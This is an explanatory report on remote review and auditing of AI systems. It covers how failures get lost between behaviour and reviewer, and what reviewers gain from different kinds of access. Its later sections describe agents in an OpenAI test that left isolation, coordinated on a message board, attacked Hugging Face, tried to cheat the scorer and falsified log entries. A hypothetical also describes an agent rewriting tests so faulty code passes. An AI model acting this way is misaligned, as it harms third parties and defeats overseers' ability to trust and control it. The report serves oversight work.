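# Remote human review of AI systems: what information is lost and how to keep it

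## How information is lost between an AI system's behaviour and its reviewer

Remote review of an AI system is done by people who are neither where the system acts nor where its operator keeps the records. They may be the operator's own staff, auditors from a certification body, government inspectors or outside researchers. They check whether the system did what it was supposed to do and, if it did not, try to work out what happened. Most of them never watch the system at work. For example, a company may run a software agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal) thousands of times a day on rented servers with nobody present.

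Review is mediated when something stands between the reviewer and the behaviour, such as a dashboard, a summary, a camera feed, a video call or another AI system. Distance and mediation often go together, but either can occur without the other. An auditor who travels to a developer's premises and is shown only a dashboard sees what she could have seen from home. A researcher on another continent who has the agent's transcripts may know much more than she does. (A transcript is the full stored record of one agent run, including its actions, the results it received and, where the developer keeps it, its reasoning.) Travelling to the site therefore improves a review only if it changes what the reviewer gets to see. Some mediation is unavoidable for a software agent, since even its developers follow its actions on a screen.

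People mostly review AI systems remotely through dashboards, audits and video links. A dashboard is a screen of counts, charts and alerts, often with links to single cases. The head of customer support at an online shop might check one each morning to see how many refund requests an AI agent settled overnight and which ones the software flagged.

In a remote audit, an auditor works off site to check whether stated requirements are met. She might examine how a hospital supervises its AI appointment scheduler by reading files in a shared folder and interviewing staff by telephone. Auditing bodies now treat this as ordinary work. The international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2024) issued guidance on remote methods for both internal and external audits. BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the British edition of the general auditing standard, responds to an industry-wide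 shift towards remote and partly remote audits.

A video link carries live or recorded pictures to someone who has to judge them. A worker in an operations centre might look through a delivery robot's camera and decide whether the robot can cross the road. This kind of judgement went wrong when a remote worker assisting a driverless Waymo car misjudged a school bus.

### The stages a failure must survive

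Suppose that an AI system does something wrong. Before a reviewer can find the failure, it has to survive five stages.

1. Recorded. The logging software has to capture it. If an agent deletes a file through a tool that nobody logs, there is nothing to review.
2. Selected. A person or a sampling rule has to put that record among those the reviewer will see.
3. Delivered legibly. The record has to arrive whole and in a readable form. Software can cut off a long log, and a weak connection can freeze a picture, a problem that the driverless-car company Cruise met in 2023 when it played a crash video to regulators over video calls.
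4. Noticed. The reviewer's attention has to fall on the right line or the right second of footage.
5. Understood in context. She has to recognise what she noticed as a failure. A refund of $400 looks ordinary to anyone who does not know that the shop's limit is $100.

In addition to the five stages, a channel back lets the reviewer ask questions and request more records, and lets the operator object to a finding or a customer object to a decision. A later stage cannot recover a failure that an earlier one lost, but the channel back sometimes can. For example, a customer who complains about a refused refund may draw attention to a case that no sampling rule selected.

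Leaving the channel back aside, the share of failures that the reviewer finds is a product. Write R for recorded, S for selected, D for delivered legibly and N for noticed and understood, two stages that are hard to measure apart. Then

P(found) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(D | R, S) × P(N | R, S, D)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each rate covers only the failures that remained after the previous stage. The table shows a worked example with invented figures.

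| Stage | Rate | Left of 100 failures | Lost at this stage | Found if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 43 |
| Selected | 0.80 | 76 | 19 | 51 |
| Delivered legibly | 0.90 | 68 | 8 | 46 |
| Noticed and understood | 0.60 | 41 | 27 | 68 |

Although none of these rates looks alarming by itself, the reviewer finds only 41 of every 100 failures. Perfect recording would add about two. Perfect selection would keep the 19 failures now lost at that stage but add only ten finds, because delivery and reading would lose 46% of those 19. Improving the weakest stage adds the most finds, even when the improvement is small. One more percentage point of noticing and understanding adds about 0.7 finds per 100 failures, compared with 0.4 for one more point of recording. Cost may still reverse this ranking, because an extra log line can be much cheaper than an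 extra hour of an expert's time.

The rates are conditional, and ignoring this gives wrong forecasts. Suppose, in another invented case, that 100 failures are all recorded and delivered. Fifty are loud, meaning that they raise an error message. The other fifty are silent defects, which trigger no error message or failed check. The sampling rule picks 95% of the loud failures and 20% of the silent ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the loud failures they see and 30% of the silent ones. On average, they see 57.5 failures and catch 45.75, or about 80%. The operator then repairs the sampling so that every failure reaches them. The simple product of the rates predicts that they will catch 80, but they catch only 60 on average, because most of the added failures are silent defects, which these reviewers usually miss. They could catch even fewer if the larger number of cases leaves them less time for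 each.

The product also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who flagged every case would score 1.0 at the last stage, even though the flags would not help anyone tell problem cases from the rest.

### What processing does to a record

Selecting, shortening and displaying a record all mean computing one thing from another, and information theory has a general result about that, the data processing inequality. In plain words, no processing of a record can add information about the behaviour behind it. Call the behaviour X, the record Y and whatever reaches the reviewer Z. If Z comes from Y alone, then

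I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

The proof is short. One can add up what Y and Z together reveal about X in either order:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Since Z comes from Y alone, it reveals nothing new about X to someone who already has Y, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Therefore I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the last term is the information lost in the display. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). Xie's lecture notes state that the two are equal exactly when the last term is zero. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a one-to-one transformation loses no information. An operator can therefore reformat a full transcript without losing information if a reader could reconstruct the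 original from the new version.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to make a piece of software pass a test, and its runs end in four equally common ways: it repairs the software, it rewrites the test so that the faulty software passes, it fails harmlessly, or it fails and deletes data. A transcript that distinguishes all four carries two bits of information about the outcome. A dashboard column that reads "passed" or "failed" carries only one, so a reviewer who sees only that column cannot tell whether the agent repaired the software or rewrote the test.

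However, the inequality doesn't account for some bits being more useful to a reviewer than others. A single warning light for rewritten tests, shown in place of the pass/fail column, would carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, less than the column does. But a reviewer who wants to know whether tests were rewritten would learn the answer from the light, while the column would remove only 0.31 of her 0.81 bits of uncertainty. So it matters a great deal whether the designer of a display knew what the reviewer would be looking for.

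The inequality has two limits, and the first concerns the reader. Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited time and skill could extract from a record. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that ideal reader with one who can use only a given set V of prediction methods. In the letters used here, the usable information in a record is

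I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error (measured as log loss) that any method in V can reach, without the record in the first term and with it in the second. If V contains every possible method, the quantity reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can raise it. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle holds as much information as the plain text but is nearly worthless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption adds nothing in the classical sense and a great deal in the practical one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take a similar view: the same data can look random or structured depending on the computing resources of the observer.

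A reviewer with ten minutes and a 3,000-line transcript is in a comparable position, and a good summary may teach her more than the transcript would. This is an analogy, because both works develop their theories for machine-learning models and neither tested summaries on auditors. A summary also helps only with what it contains. If its author left out the deleted file, a reader can't learn about it from the summary, even with more time.

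The other limit is that the inequality holds only "in the absence of additional information sources" (*Divergence, Entropy, Information*, 2017). A reviewer who can open the underlying record is no longer confined to Z and can learn up to I(X;Y). If she can also question the operator, run the system again or hear from a customer, she has evidence that never passed through the record and may learn even more. This is the formal reason for wanting a channel back, and it explains why a summary that links to its source is safer than the same summary alone, at least for a reviewer with time to follow the links.

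### Shared understanding and the choice of medium

A reviewer can misread even a complete record, because the people who produced it knew things that she does not. Psychologists of language study this problem in terms of common ground, the knowledge that the parties to a conversation know they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build it. To ask a question, a speaker must do more than utter it. Both sides must come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a process called grounding. The listener may not have noticed the utterance, may have noticed it but not heard it correctly, may have heard it correctly but not grasped what the speaker meant, or may have understood it. These states closely resemble the last stages at which information about a failure can be lost. According to Clark and Brennan, people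 look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a fitting reply or steady attention, rather than simply assuming it until something goes wrong.

Remote media remove some of that evidence. On a video call the parties can see and hear each other, but they do not share surroundings, and neither can be sure what the other is looking at. An engineer who says "this alert here" may not realise that the auditor has a different page open, whereas in the same room he would probably see it at once. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, report that pairs working on a physical task communicate and perform better when both can see the workspace. A dashboard removes more evidence than a call, because nobody is there to notice that the reader looks puzzled. However, speech fades, and Clark and Brennan include letters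 and e-mail, but not face-to-face talk or video calls, among the media whose messages the parties can go back over.

The management paper *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) defines richness as the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval. It ranks face-to-face talk as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, personal documents such as letters, impersonal written documents and, last, numeric documents. Under uncertainty, people have a clear question and need data to answer it, so lean media work well. Under equivocality, the situation has several conflicting readings and it is unclear what to ask, so people need rich media to settle on an interpretation. Daft and Lengel's closest equivalent to a dashboard is the formal information system of periodic reports and databases, which they consider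 unable to resolve equivocal issues. On this account, a dashboard can show the shop's head of support how many refunds exceeded the limit, but she would have to talk with colleagues to decide whether the agent misled a customer or misunderstood him.

The main objection is that media cannot be ranked on a single scale. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Rethinking Media Richness*, compare them on five capabilities, including speed of feedback and the chance to re-examine a message, and no medium ranks highest on all five. Face-to-face talk scores high on feedback and low on re-examination, and written mail does the reverse. They also argue that every task involves both conveying information and agreeing on what it means, so it is a mistake to look for one best medium per task.

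Experiments have mostly gone against the theory as well. *The Effect of Medium and Task on Dyadic Communication* (Kinney and Watson, 1992) compared face-to-face, telephone and text conversations between pairs and found no support for it. In *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, two-person teams worked over computer text or video, and matching the richer medium to the more equivocal task improved neither the quality nor the speed of their decisions. However, *Task Analyzability, Use of New Media, and Effectiveness*, a study of e-mail, voice mail, databases and videoconferencing in working organisations, found mixed results with modest support. None of these studies involved people reviewing an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence here. Still, the theory's ranking of media looks like a poor basis for preferring a meeting to a file. An auditor needs quick answers when asking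 an engineer what they meant by a log entry, but needs to reread the text when checking whether that entry contradicts another forty pages earlier.

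## Deciding whether to audit remotely or on site

An auditor who can question engineers by video and reread their logs afterwards may not need to visit them. Whether she should visit depends on who controls what she sees at each step of a remote audit, and on what auditors have missed when working remotely.

### How a remote audit runs

Remote audits follow the same order as on-site ones. The auditor reviews documents, interviews staff, tours the premises and holds a closing meeting. The two sides agree on the tools beforehand and test them. *Conduct of remote inspections* (Wakelin-Smith and Vinter, 2021), written by two inspectors at the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, describes the process.

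For the document review, the auditor sends a list of requests and the organisation's staff choose which files to upload to a shared portal. She has much more control if they give her a login, because she can open records that nobody mentioned to her. MHRA inspectors ask for direct access where possible. Otherwise a member of staff shares a screen and opens files on request, which Wakelin-Smith and Vinter consider less than ideal. They also came across laboratory instruments with no network connection, and paper logbooks that someone had to scan before an inspector could read them.

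Interviews take place by video call. The auditor chooses the questions and can ask for a particular person, but the organisation arranges the call and she can't tell who else is in the room. According to Wakelin-Smith and Vinter, inspectors lose the unplanned conversation. On site, an auditor might ask a passing nurse how he uses a piece of software. In a remote audit she has to book a call with him, which gives him and his manager time to prepare.

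On a video tour, staff walk round the site with a phone or tablet. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter suggest having one person present the site while another holds the camera. The auditor can ask them to open a cupboard or go back, but they choose the angle and the pace, and she sees nothing outside the frame. She can regain some control by setting the route. In *Real-time virtual infection prevention and control assessments in skilled nursing homes*, Ostrowsky, Weil and colleagues (2021) describe inspecting New York nursing homes by video. Each tour began outside the entrance and went on to the temperature-screening station, the lobby and a floor where staff were taking infection precautions. Even so, Preferred by Nature, an organisation that certifies forests and farms, acknowledges that auditors may overlook subtle safety problems on a video tour.

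At the closing meeting, the auditor presents her findings and the organisation responds. She decides what goes into the report, but the organisation can end her access to the portal. *Remote audits*, an article on audits of companies that run clinical trials, recommends agreeing before the audit ends on how long she will keep that access, since some of her requests will probably still be open.

### What the comparisons found

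A nonconformity is an auditor's recorded finding that a requirement is not met. Preferred by Nature's *Prevalence and types of non-conformities identified in on-site vs remote audits* counts nonconformities in over 20,000 audits from 2018 to 2022. The audits checked forests, farms and companies against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Rainforest Alliance. On average, on-site audits recorded more nonconformities than remote audits in all three categories studied (environmental, social and systems), up to four times as many. Preferred by Nature concludes that on-site work is irreplaceable but recommends combining it with remote auditing.

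Nobody assigned the audits at random, so the result does not show that travelling makes an auditor four times as good at finding problems. Rainforest Alliance's *Policy on Remote Audits* allowed remote audits of every supply-chain company between July 2021 and June 2022, but kept farm audits on site where the pandemic permitted. Farms also tend to have more problems. Nordic ESG Lab, a research group at Copenhagen Business School, found more nonconformities in Preferred by Nature's records for forestry and farming than for chain of custody, which covers the companies that process and trade the goods.

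Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit of a farm finds four nonconformities and an audit of a trader finds one, whether the audit is remote or on site. If farms make up 90% of on-site audits and 10% of remote ones, and traders make up the rest, on-site audits will average 3.7 nonconformities and remote audits 1.3. The on-site average is nearly three times as high, even though both methods work equally well. A fair comparison would compare farms with farms and traders with traders.

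The pandemic also changed which sites auditors could reach. In medicines manufacturing, inspections fell from over 200 a month to about 125 after 1 March 2020 (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2021). If forest and farm auditors likewise travelled only to the sites that worried them most, they would have found more problems on site for that reason alone.

"Remote" also had a narrow meaning here. Preferred by Nature's *Remote auditing when abnormal becomes new normal* treats remote audits and desk audits as the same thing, and according to Nordic ESG Lab, remote audits during the pandemic concentrated on the procedural parts of the standards. An auditor who mainly checks procedures will record few environmental or social problems. The study is therefore good evidence that these remote audits recorded less than visits did, but it offers little evidence of what a live video audit of the same farm would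 have found.

Clinical trials allow closer comparisons. A trial monitor checks the case report forms, which a hospital uses to report data to the trial's sponsor, against the patients' original records. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials*, compared findings from the same trials at Beijing Cancer Hospital when monitors worked on site, from February to July 2019, and when they worked remotely, in the same months of 2020.

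| Errors or omissions per 100 participants | On site, 2019 | Remote, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | 72 | 72 |
| Original records | 78 | 12 |
| Adverse events | 57 | 39 |
| Informed consent | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Visits not held as planned | 52 | 64 |
| Drug not given as planned | 25 | 54 |

The total fell by less than a fifth, from 355 to 290 per 100 participants, but the drop for original records was much larger. Remote monitors found just as many errors in case report forms, so they were probably not less careful in general. Perhaps they could see the hospital's electronic systems but not its paper files, where a missing signature would show.

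However, the pandemic complicates this comparison too. It disrupted visits and treatment, so the rise in those findings may reflect real deviations. Monitors may have corrected many original records in 2019, leaving fewer errors a year later. Patients normally sign consent forms when they enrol, and the hospital was enrolling only 28 new patients a month, about a sixth of the 2019 number, which alone could explain the fivefold fall in consent findings.

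Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues (2013), in *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning 32 trial participants to remote or on-site checking. In the adult trial, the remote monitor could not find 14 of 2,965 values (0.47%). She found disagreements between form and record at nearly the same rate as on-site checking did (10.8% of values against 10.0%). Remote checking took slightly longer, 0.50 minutes per value against 0.39, but the difference could be due to chance in such a small trial.

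A much larger study of 136 Japanese hospitals, *Validation of data quality in a nationwide gastroenterological surgical database* (Hasegawa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2020), also found no overall difference. The database agreed with the medical records for 98.2% of items in remote audits and 98.0% in site visits, and remote audits took 10.0 minutes per case instead of 13.7. But the hospitals chose the type of audit, and those that chose remote copied the records themselves and posted them to the auditors. High agreement can also mean either that the data were accurate or that the auditor overlooked errors.

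Yamada, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, had the records of the same eight trial participants checked both remotely and on site. For the remote check, hospital staff photographed documents from an agreed list, and a monitor read the photographs. Yamada and colleagues conclude that this method can detect all 53 critical errors. They counted an error as detectable if it appeared in a photograph, and they had drawn up the list to cover all the critical data, so the result mostly confirms that staff followed the list. Staff did this accurately but uploaded the photographs a median of 80 days after each visit, when the plan allowed two weeks. The paper's affiliations include the company that makes the photograph system.

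In these last three studies, the checker compared one written value with another, which requires only the documents. The New York nursing home study is more informative about judging a room or a person's conduct. Managers at 92 homes answered a checklist by telephone, and 71% of the homes reported adequate access to hand rub on their units. Ostrowsky and colleagues then toured by video the 26 homes that agreed to it, and saw accessible hand rub in only 38% of them. The video also showed empty supply carts and staff wearing protective equipment incorrectly, which the telephone checklist could not capture.

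The gap between 71% and 38% may overstate how far managers misreported. About 27 homes had admitted the problem by telephone, and the roughly 16 homes where video showed the problem could all be among them. The study also did not repeat the tours in person, so it shows what video adds to self-report but not what video misses.

Medicines regulators have reached a similar judgement from experience. EMA's *International regulators’ reflections on remote approaches to GCP and GMP regulatory oversight* reports that an international group of regulators found remote inspections useful during the pandemic, but concluded that they could not fully replace visits. After the MHRA had carried out over 750 remote inspections, one of its inspectors still named factories making sterile medicines as unsuitable for remote inspection, according to ECA Academy's *MHRA conducted over 750 Inspections remotely*.

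### What the rules allow

The ISO/IEC guidance on remote methods supplements ISO 19011, the general auditing standard. Both are advisory and leave the choice of method to the people who plan the audit.

Certifiers also face binding rules. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) coordinated the national bodies that accredit certifiers until it closed on 1 January 2026. It refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated for current information. IAF's document on remote tools, MD 4, had an application date of 30 January 2026, even though IAF had closed by then, and the Czech Accreditation Institute published a translation that February.

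IAF MD 4 (2025) requires the auditor and the audited party to agree on the use of remote tools before the audit. If they cannot agree, the auditor must use other methods, so an organisation cannot avoid the audit by refusing video. The auditor must also document the risks that remote tools pose to the audit and check that everyone has the necessary equipment. The auditor must state in the report how extensively they used the tools and how well the tools worked, so that readers can see which conclusions rest on a video call.

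MD 4 also defines a virtual site, an online environment where people can carry out an organisation's work wherever they are. The definition excludes processes that need a physical setting, such as warehousing. A chatbot that a company runs and supervises entirely online might qualify, but a hospital's triage desk would not, because the patients have to be there.

Some certification schemes set firmer limits. Under SQF, a food-safety scheme, at most half of an audit's duration can be remote, and the on-site part must normally follow within 30 days. NSF's *Understanding SQF Partial Remote Audit* says auditors may not use remote methods for unannounced audits. At their 2021 General Assembly, the FSC's members voted down a motion to widen remote auditing beyond the pandemic, according to Preferred by Nature.

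In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its latest guidance on remote checks, which it calls remote regulatory assessments. The guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), is not binding on the agency or the public. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Remote Regulatory Assessments* lists records requests, livestreamed video, teleconferences and screen sharing among the tools used. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) explains that companies must take part when the agency acts under its statutory powers and may otherwise decline. Under those powers, the agency can, for example, request records before an inspection or in place of one.

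A remote assessment is not legally an inspection. According to FDA slides on clinical trials, no official enters the premises or presents credentials, and the agency does not issue a Form 483, which inspectors use to list objectionable conditions. It can still give its observations in writing.

### The case for remote auditing

Defenders of remote auditing mostly argue that it costs less and reaches more sites. Mealer and colleagues cite an estimate that monitors spend about 46% of their on-site time checking trial data against original records, and they expect remote access to make more frequent checks affordable. Ostrowsky and colleagues estimate that working remotely let them reach four times as many nursing homes as they could have visited. Remote auditing also makes distance less important when choosing an expert. A few infection control specialists could advise homes across 14 counties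 during an emergency, and MHRA inspectors can analyse laboratory data in their own office with their own software.

Checking more often can make up for using a weaker method, but only for faults that the method can detect. Suppose that one visit finds 80% of lasting faults and one remote check finds 40%. If each remote check has an independent 40% chance of finding any given fault, four checks will find about 87%, more than the visit. But suppose instead that half the faults show up in records, where each remote check finds 80% of them, and the other half never do. One check still finds 40% of all faults, but four find about 50%, which is the most that any number of remote checks could find.

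On-site audits are also a weaker benchmark than the comparisons suggest. *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* reviewed 333 audits from 2000 to 2013. The audits produced 188 findings, but only one audit revealed a fault likely to have affected laboratory results. Inspectors also differ widely in how many findings they record. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* reports that when American and European regulators inspected the same 26 trial sites, the Americans recorded 170 findings and the Europeans 320. If a remote audit records half as many findings as a visit, the gap may therefore be no larger than the gap between visits by two different agencies.

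This is a good reason not to treat a site visit as proof that all is well, but a weaker reason for auditing remotely, because a remote auditor with the same trivial checklist would find the same trivial faults. Many organisations seem to want both methods. In a survey reported in Food Safety News' *Survey supports continued use of remote option for audits* (2021), 60% preferred a blend of remote and on-site audits once restrictions ended, and 19% preferred fully remote audits.

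### A decision procedure for a triage tool

None of the comparisons above tested an auditor of an AI system, so what follows is a proposal. It follows the approach of Mealer and colleagues, who listed a trial monitor's tasks and marked those suited to remote access. For example, they marked checking data against source records, but not verifying how a hospital stores the trial drug.

For example, an auditor might review emergency department software that suggests an urgency level for each arriving patient, which a nurse then accepts or changes. The auditor can sort her questions in four steps.

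1. Split the audit into narrow questions. "Is the tool safe?" is too broad to assign to a method. "How many patients rated non-urgent needed intensive care within a day?" is narrow enough.
2. For each question, ask whether the software records the answer automatically. If it does, work remotely. If staff have to type it in, the record contains only their version, and someone should compare a sample with what actually happens.
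3. Ask whether she can retrieve the records herself. If the hospital selects them, she should treat them as its own account until she has checked some cases independently.
4. For the questions that remain, ask whether a camera would show the answer and whether staff would act normally on an arranged tour. Unless both are true, somebody has to go.

The table applies these steps to ten questions.

| Question | Where to look | Reason |
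|---|---|---|
| Which version of the tool was running on a given day? | Records | The software logs it, and an observer can't see it. |
| How often do nurses change the suggested level, and in which direction? | Records | The log holds both levels for every patient. |
| Do patients rated non-urgent later deteriorate? | Records | Serious cases are rare and may take days to appear, so one shift would show too few. |
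| Does the tool underrate some groups of patients? | Records | The answer needs thousands of cases, and a record of which group each patient belongs to. |
| How long was the tool out of service last month? | Records | Error logs carry times, while staff may forget short failures. |
| Do nurses know when they should overrule the tool? | Video interview | They can explain their reasoning on a call, preferably without a manager present. |
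| Do nurses assess the patient before accepting a suggestion? | Watching staff | A careful acceptance and a careless one leave the same log entry. |
| Do staff enter what the patient actually told them? | Watching staff | The record contains only what they typed, so someone has to hear the conversation. |
| Do staff work around the tool, for instance by filling it in after they have decided? | Watching staff | The entries can look normal, and nobody is likely to demonstrate a shortcut on a tour. |
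| Do nurses notice its warnings when the department is crowded? | Watching staff | The log shows that a warning appeared, but not whether anyone looked up. |

Records can still help with questions that need an observer. If the log shows that nurses accept 97% of suggestions, the tool may be very good, or the nurses may have stopped checking it. Usually accepting within two seconds raises suspicion, but a nurse who had already examined the patient would be just as quick. The auditor therefore has to watch what nurses do before they click. Live video is a poor substitute here because it would show patients at a vulnerable moment. Ostrowsky and colleagues kept residents out of view as far as possible and recorded nothing.

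It makes sense to review the records first and use them to plan the visit. *A centralized hybrid model for regulatory inspection readiness* describes an inspector who read the records of radiotherapy sites about 14 days before visiting and estimated that this took one to two hours per site. The sites supplied missing records and corrected unclear ones before he arrived. This leaves more of the visit for observation but gives staff about two weeks to tidy up, so an auditor should keep a copy of the original records.

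For the triage tool, the auditor could then observe the shifts with the most unusual acceptance rates, plus a few chosen at random because the worst practice may not show up in the records. The hospital should know which month she will come but not which shift. Staff may still be more careful while she watches. If they skip a check even then, they probably skip it when she is away too, but a faultless shift is weaker evidence that they always check.

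## Getting the records: selection, completeness and access

The conclusions a reviewer can draw about an AI developer depend on which records she gets and whether she can tell how much is missing. An auditor of hospital software can check some of the hospital's records by watching a shift, but the reviewer has much less to watch because the AI agents ran on the developer's servers, often weeks earlier. The developer also holds the transcripts and may regard parts of them as trade secrets.

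### What a developer can give a reviewer

Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can find much more with white-box access to a model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer trained and deployed it. They also wanted auditors to disclose their level of access, because readers need to know it to interpret an audit that found no problems.

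Agents have since made the records of past runs as important as the model itself. The table lists the main things a developer can offer. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions, and "raw" means the original text rather than a summary.

| What the reviewer gets | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Whether the model will do something under conditions she sets | What it did last month with other tools and instructions |
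| Transcripts that the developer selected | That a behaviour happened at least once | How common it is, and whether worse cases exist |
| Raw chain of thought | What reasons an agent wrote down | Whether those reasons really drove the action |
| Search over all logs | How common a behaviour is, and whether a known event appears anywhere | Anything that nobody logged or that her search terms miss |
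| Staff interviews | How staff produced the records, and what else she could ask for | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |
| Presence on the premises | Questions about material that cannot leave the building | Anything in systems she still cannot open |

Having a lot of one kind of access does not make up for lacking another. Suppose an agent uploads harmful code with a harmless-looking description. Its transcript shows the upload, and its chain of thought may show whether it chose the description to avoid notice. The reviewer needs to be able to search all the logs to learn whether fifty other agents did the same. She may have to ask the staff whether a person would normally have checked the upload.

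Some reviewers work mainly from the developer's own documents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, lists what METR received: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such documents let a reviewer judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, but not whether the developer left out contrary evidence.

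For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' chains of thought. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

Developers give security and trade secrets as their two main reasons for limiting access. Every extra login gives a thief another way in, and a transcript may reveal how a developer trains its models. An evaluator can reduce the security risk. METR (2026), for example, describes automated checks on new logins and security tests at least once a year. Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same facts can matter for safety. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access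 in AI safety push*). For example, if a company has trained its agents to cooperate, a reviewer may need to know how it did so to explain why they cooperated in something harmful.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of records. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

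Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used an estimated $400,000 of free credits to run its models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about the attack, including one that OpenAI had added. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded several questions that METR had earlier recommended asking after such incidents, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

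The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises but could not search its systems themselves. They had to request each dataset, and OpenAI staff retrieved it. They also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut that model down after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators did receive raw chains of thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

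They planned to spend two days there. They ended up spending six, over three visits, because the early data left too much uncertain.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Too little time with the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
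| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, with most messages traced to their authors |

OpenAI chose the 285 or so early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses the agents had used. This is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it can miss agents that planned or supported the attack without interacting with Hugging Face. Those agents matter to anyone asking how the attack began.

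For the August 15–16 visit, OpenAI searched instead for the location of the main message board. This returned 1,196 transcripts from 7 to 13 July, some of which the investigators already had. The search was simple enough that they could see what it would miss, mainly agents that communicated only through other channels.

Several findings changed as the data grew. The investigators had assumed that PHASEONE, a word found on the board and in the agents' reasoning, meant a phase of some project. They learned from the larger set that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active, so an account based on the earlier reading would have missed a leading coordinator.

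They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one consistent agent. Once they could trace almost any message to the transcript behind it, they became more confident that it usually did. They could then follow single agents through the incident and describe how hundreds of them divided up joint projects. They also learned that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though every case they noticed was small.

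Parts of the published report use incomplete data because the investigators lacked time to repeat some of the earlier analyses on the full data. They mark a number of these analyses in footnotes.

They seem to have obtained the larger set partly because they estimated how much was missing from the smaller one. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, adding that they could go ahead without it if they described the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. After their second visit, they estimated that the 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with more messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to work with a more complete set.

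### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. This made it hard to tell which agents had influenced others, because when two agents tried the same trick, the investigators needed to know which had tried it first. OpenAI said that limits on time and computing power prevented it from recovering the missing times.

The investigators therefore estimated when each step happened. The real time sometimes appeared during an agent's work, for example when it ran a command that displays the date. The investigators assumed that all steps between two such points took equally long. If the time was 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would place step 110 at 14:05.

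Each test of the method hid one known time and compared it with an estimate made from the times around it. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The tests probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a nearby known time makes estimation easier. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the method was accurate to within a few minutes on those.

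Errors of this size hardly affect the investigators' account of how the attack developed over several days, but they matter a great deal when two agents acted within the same minute, or when an action falls near the start or end of a run, where an estimate may be hours off.

### Relying on AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) long. The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check closely.

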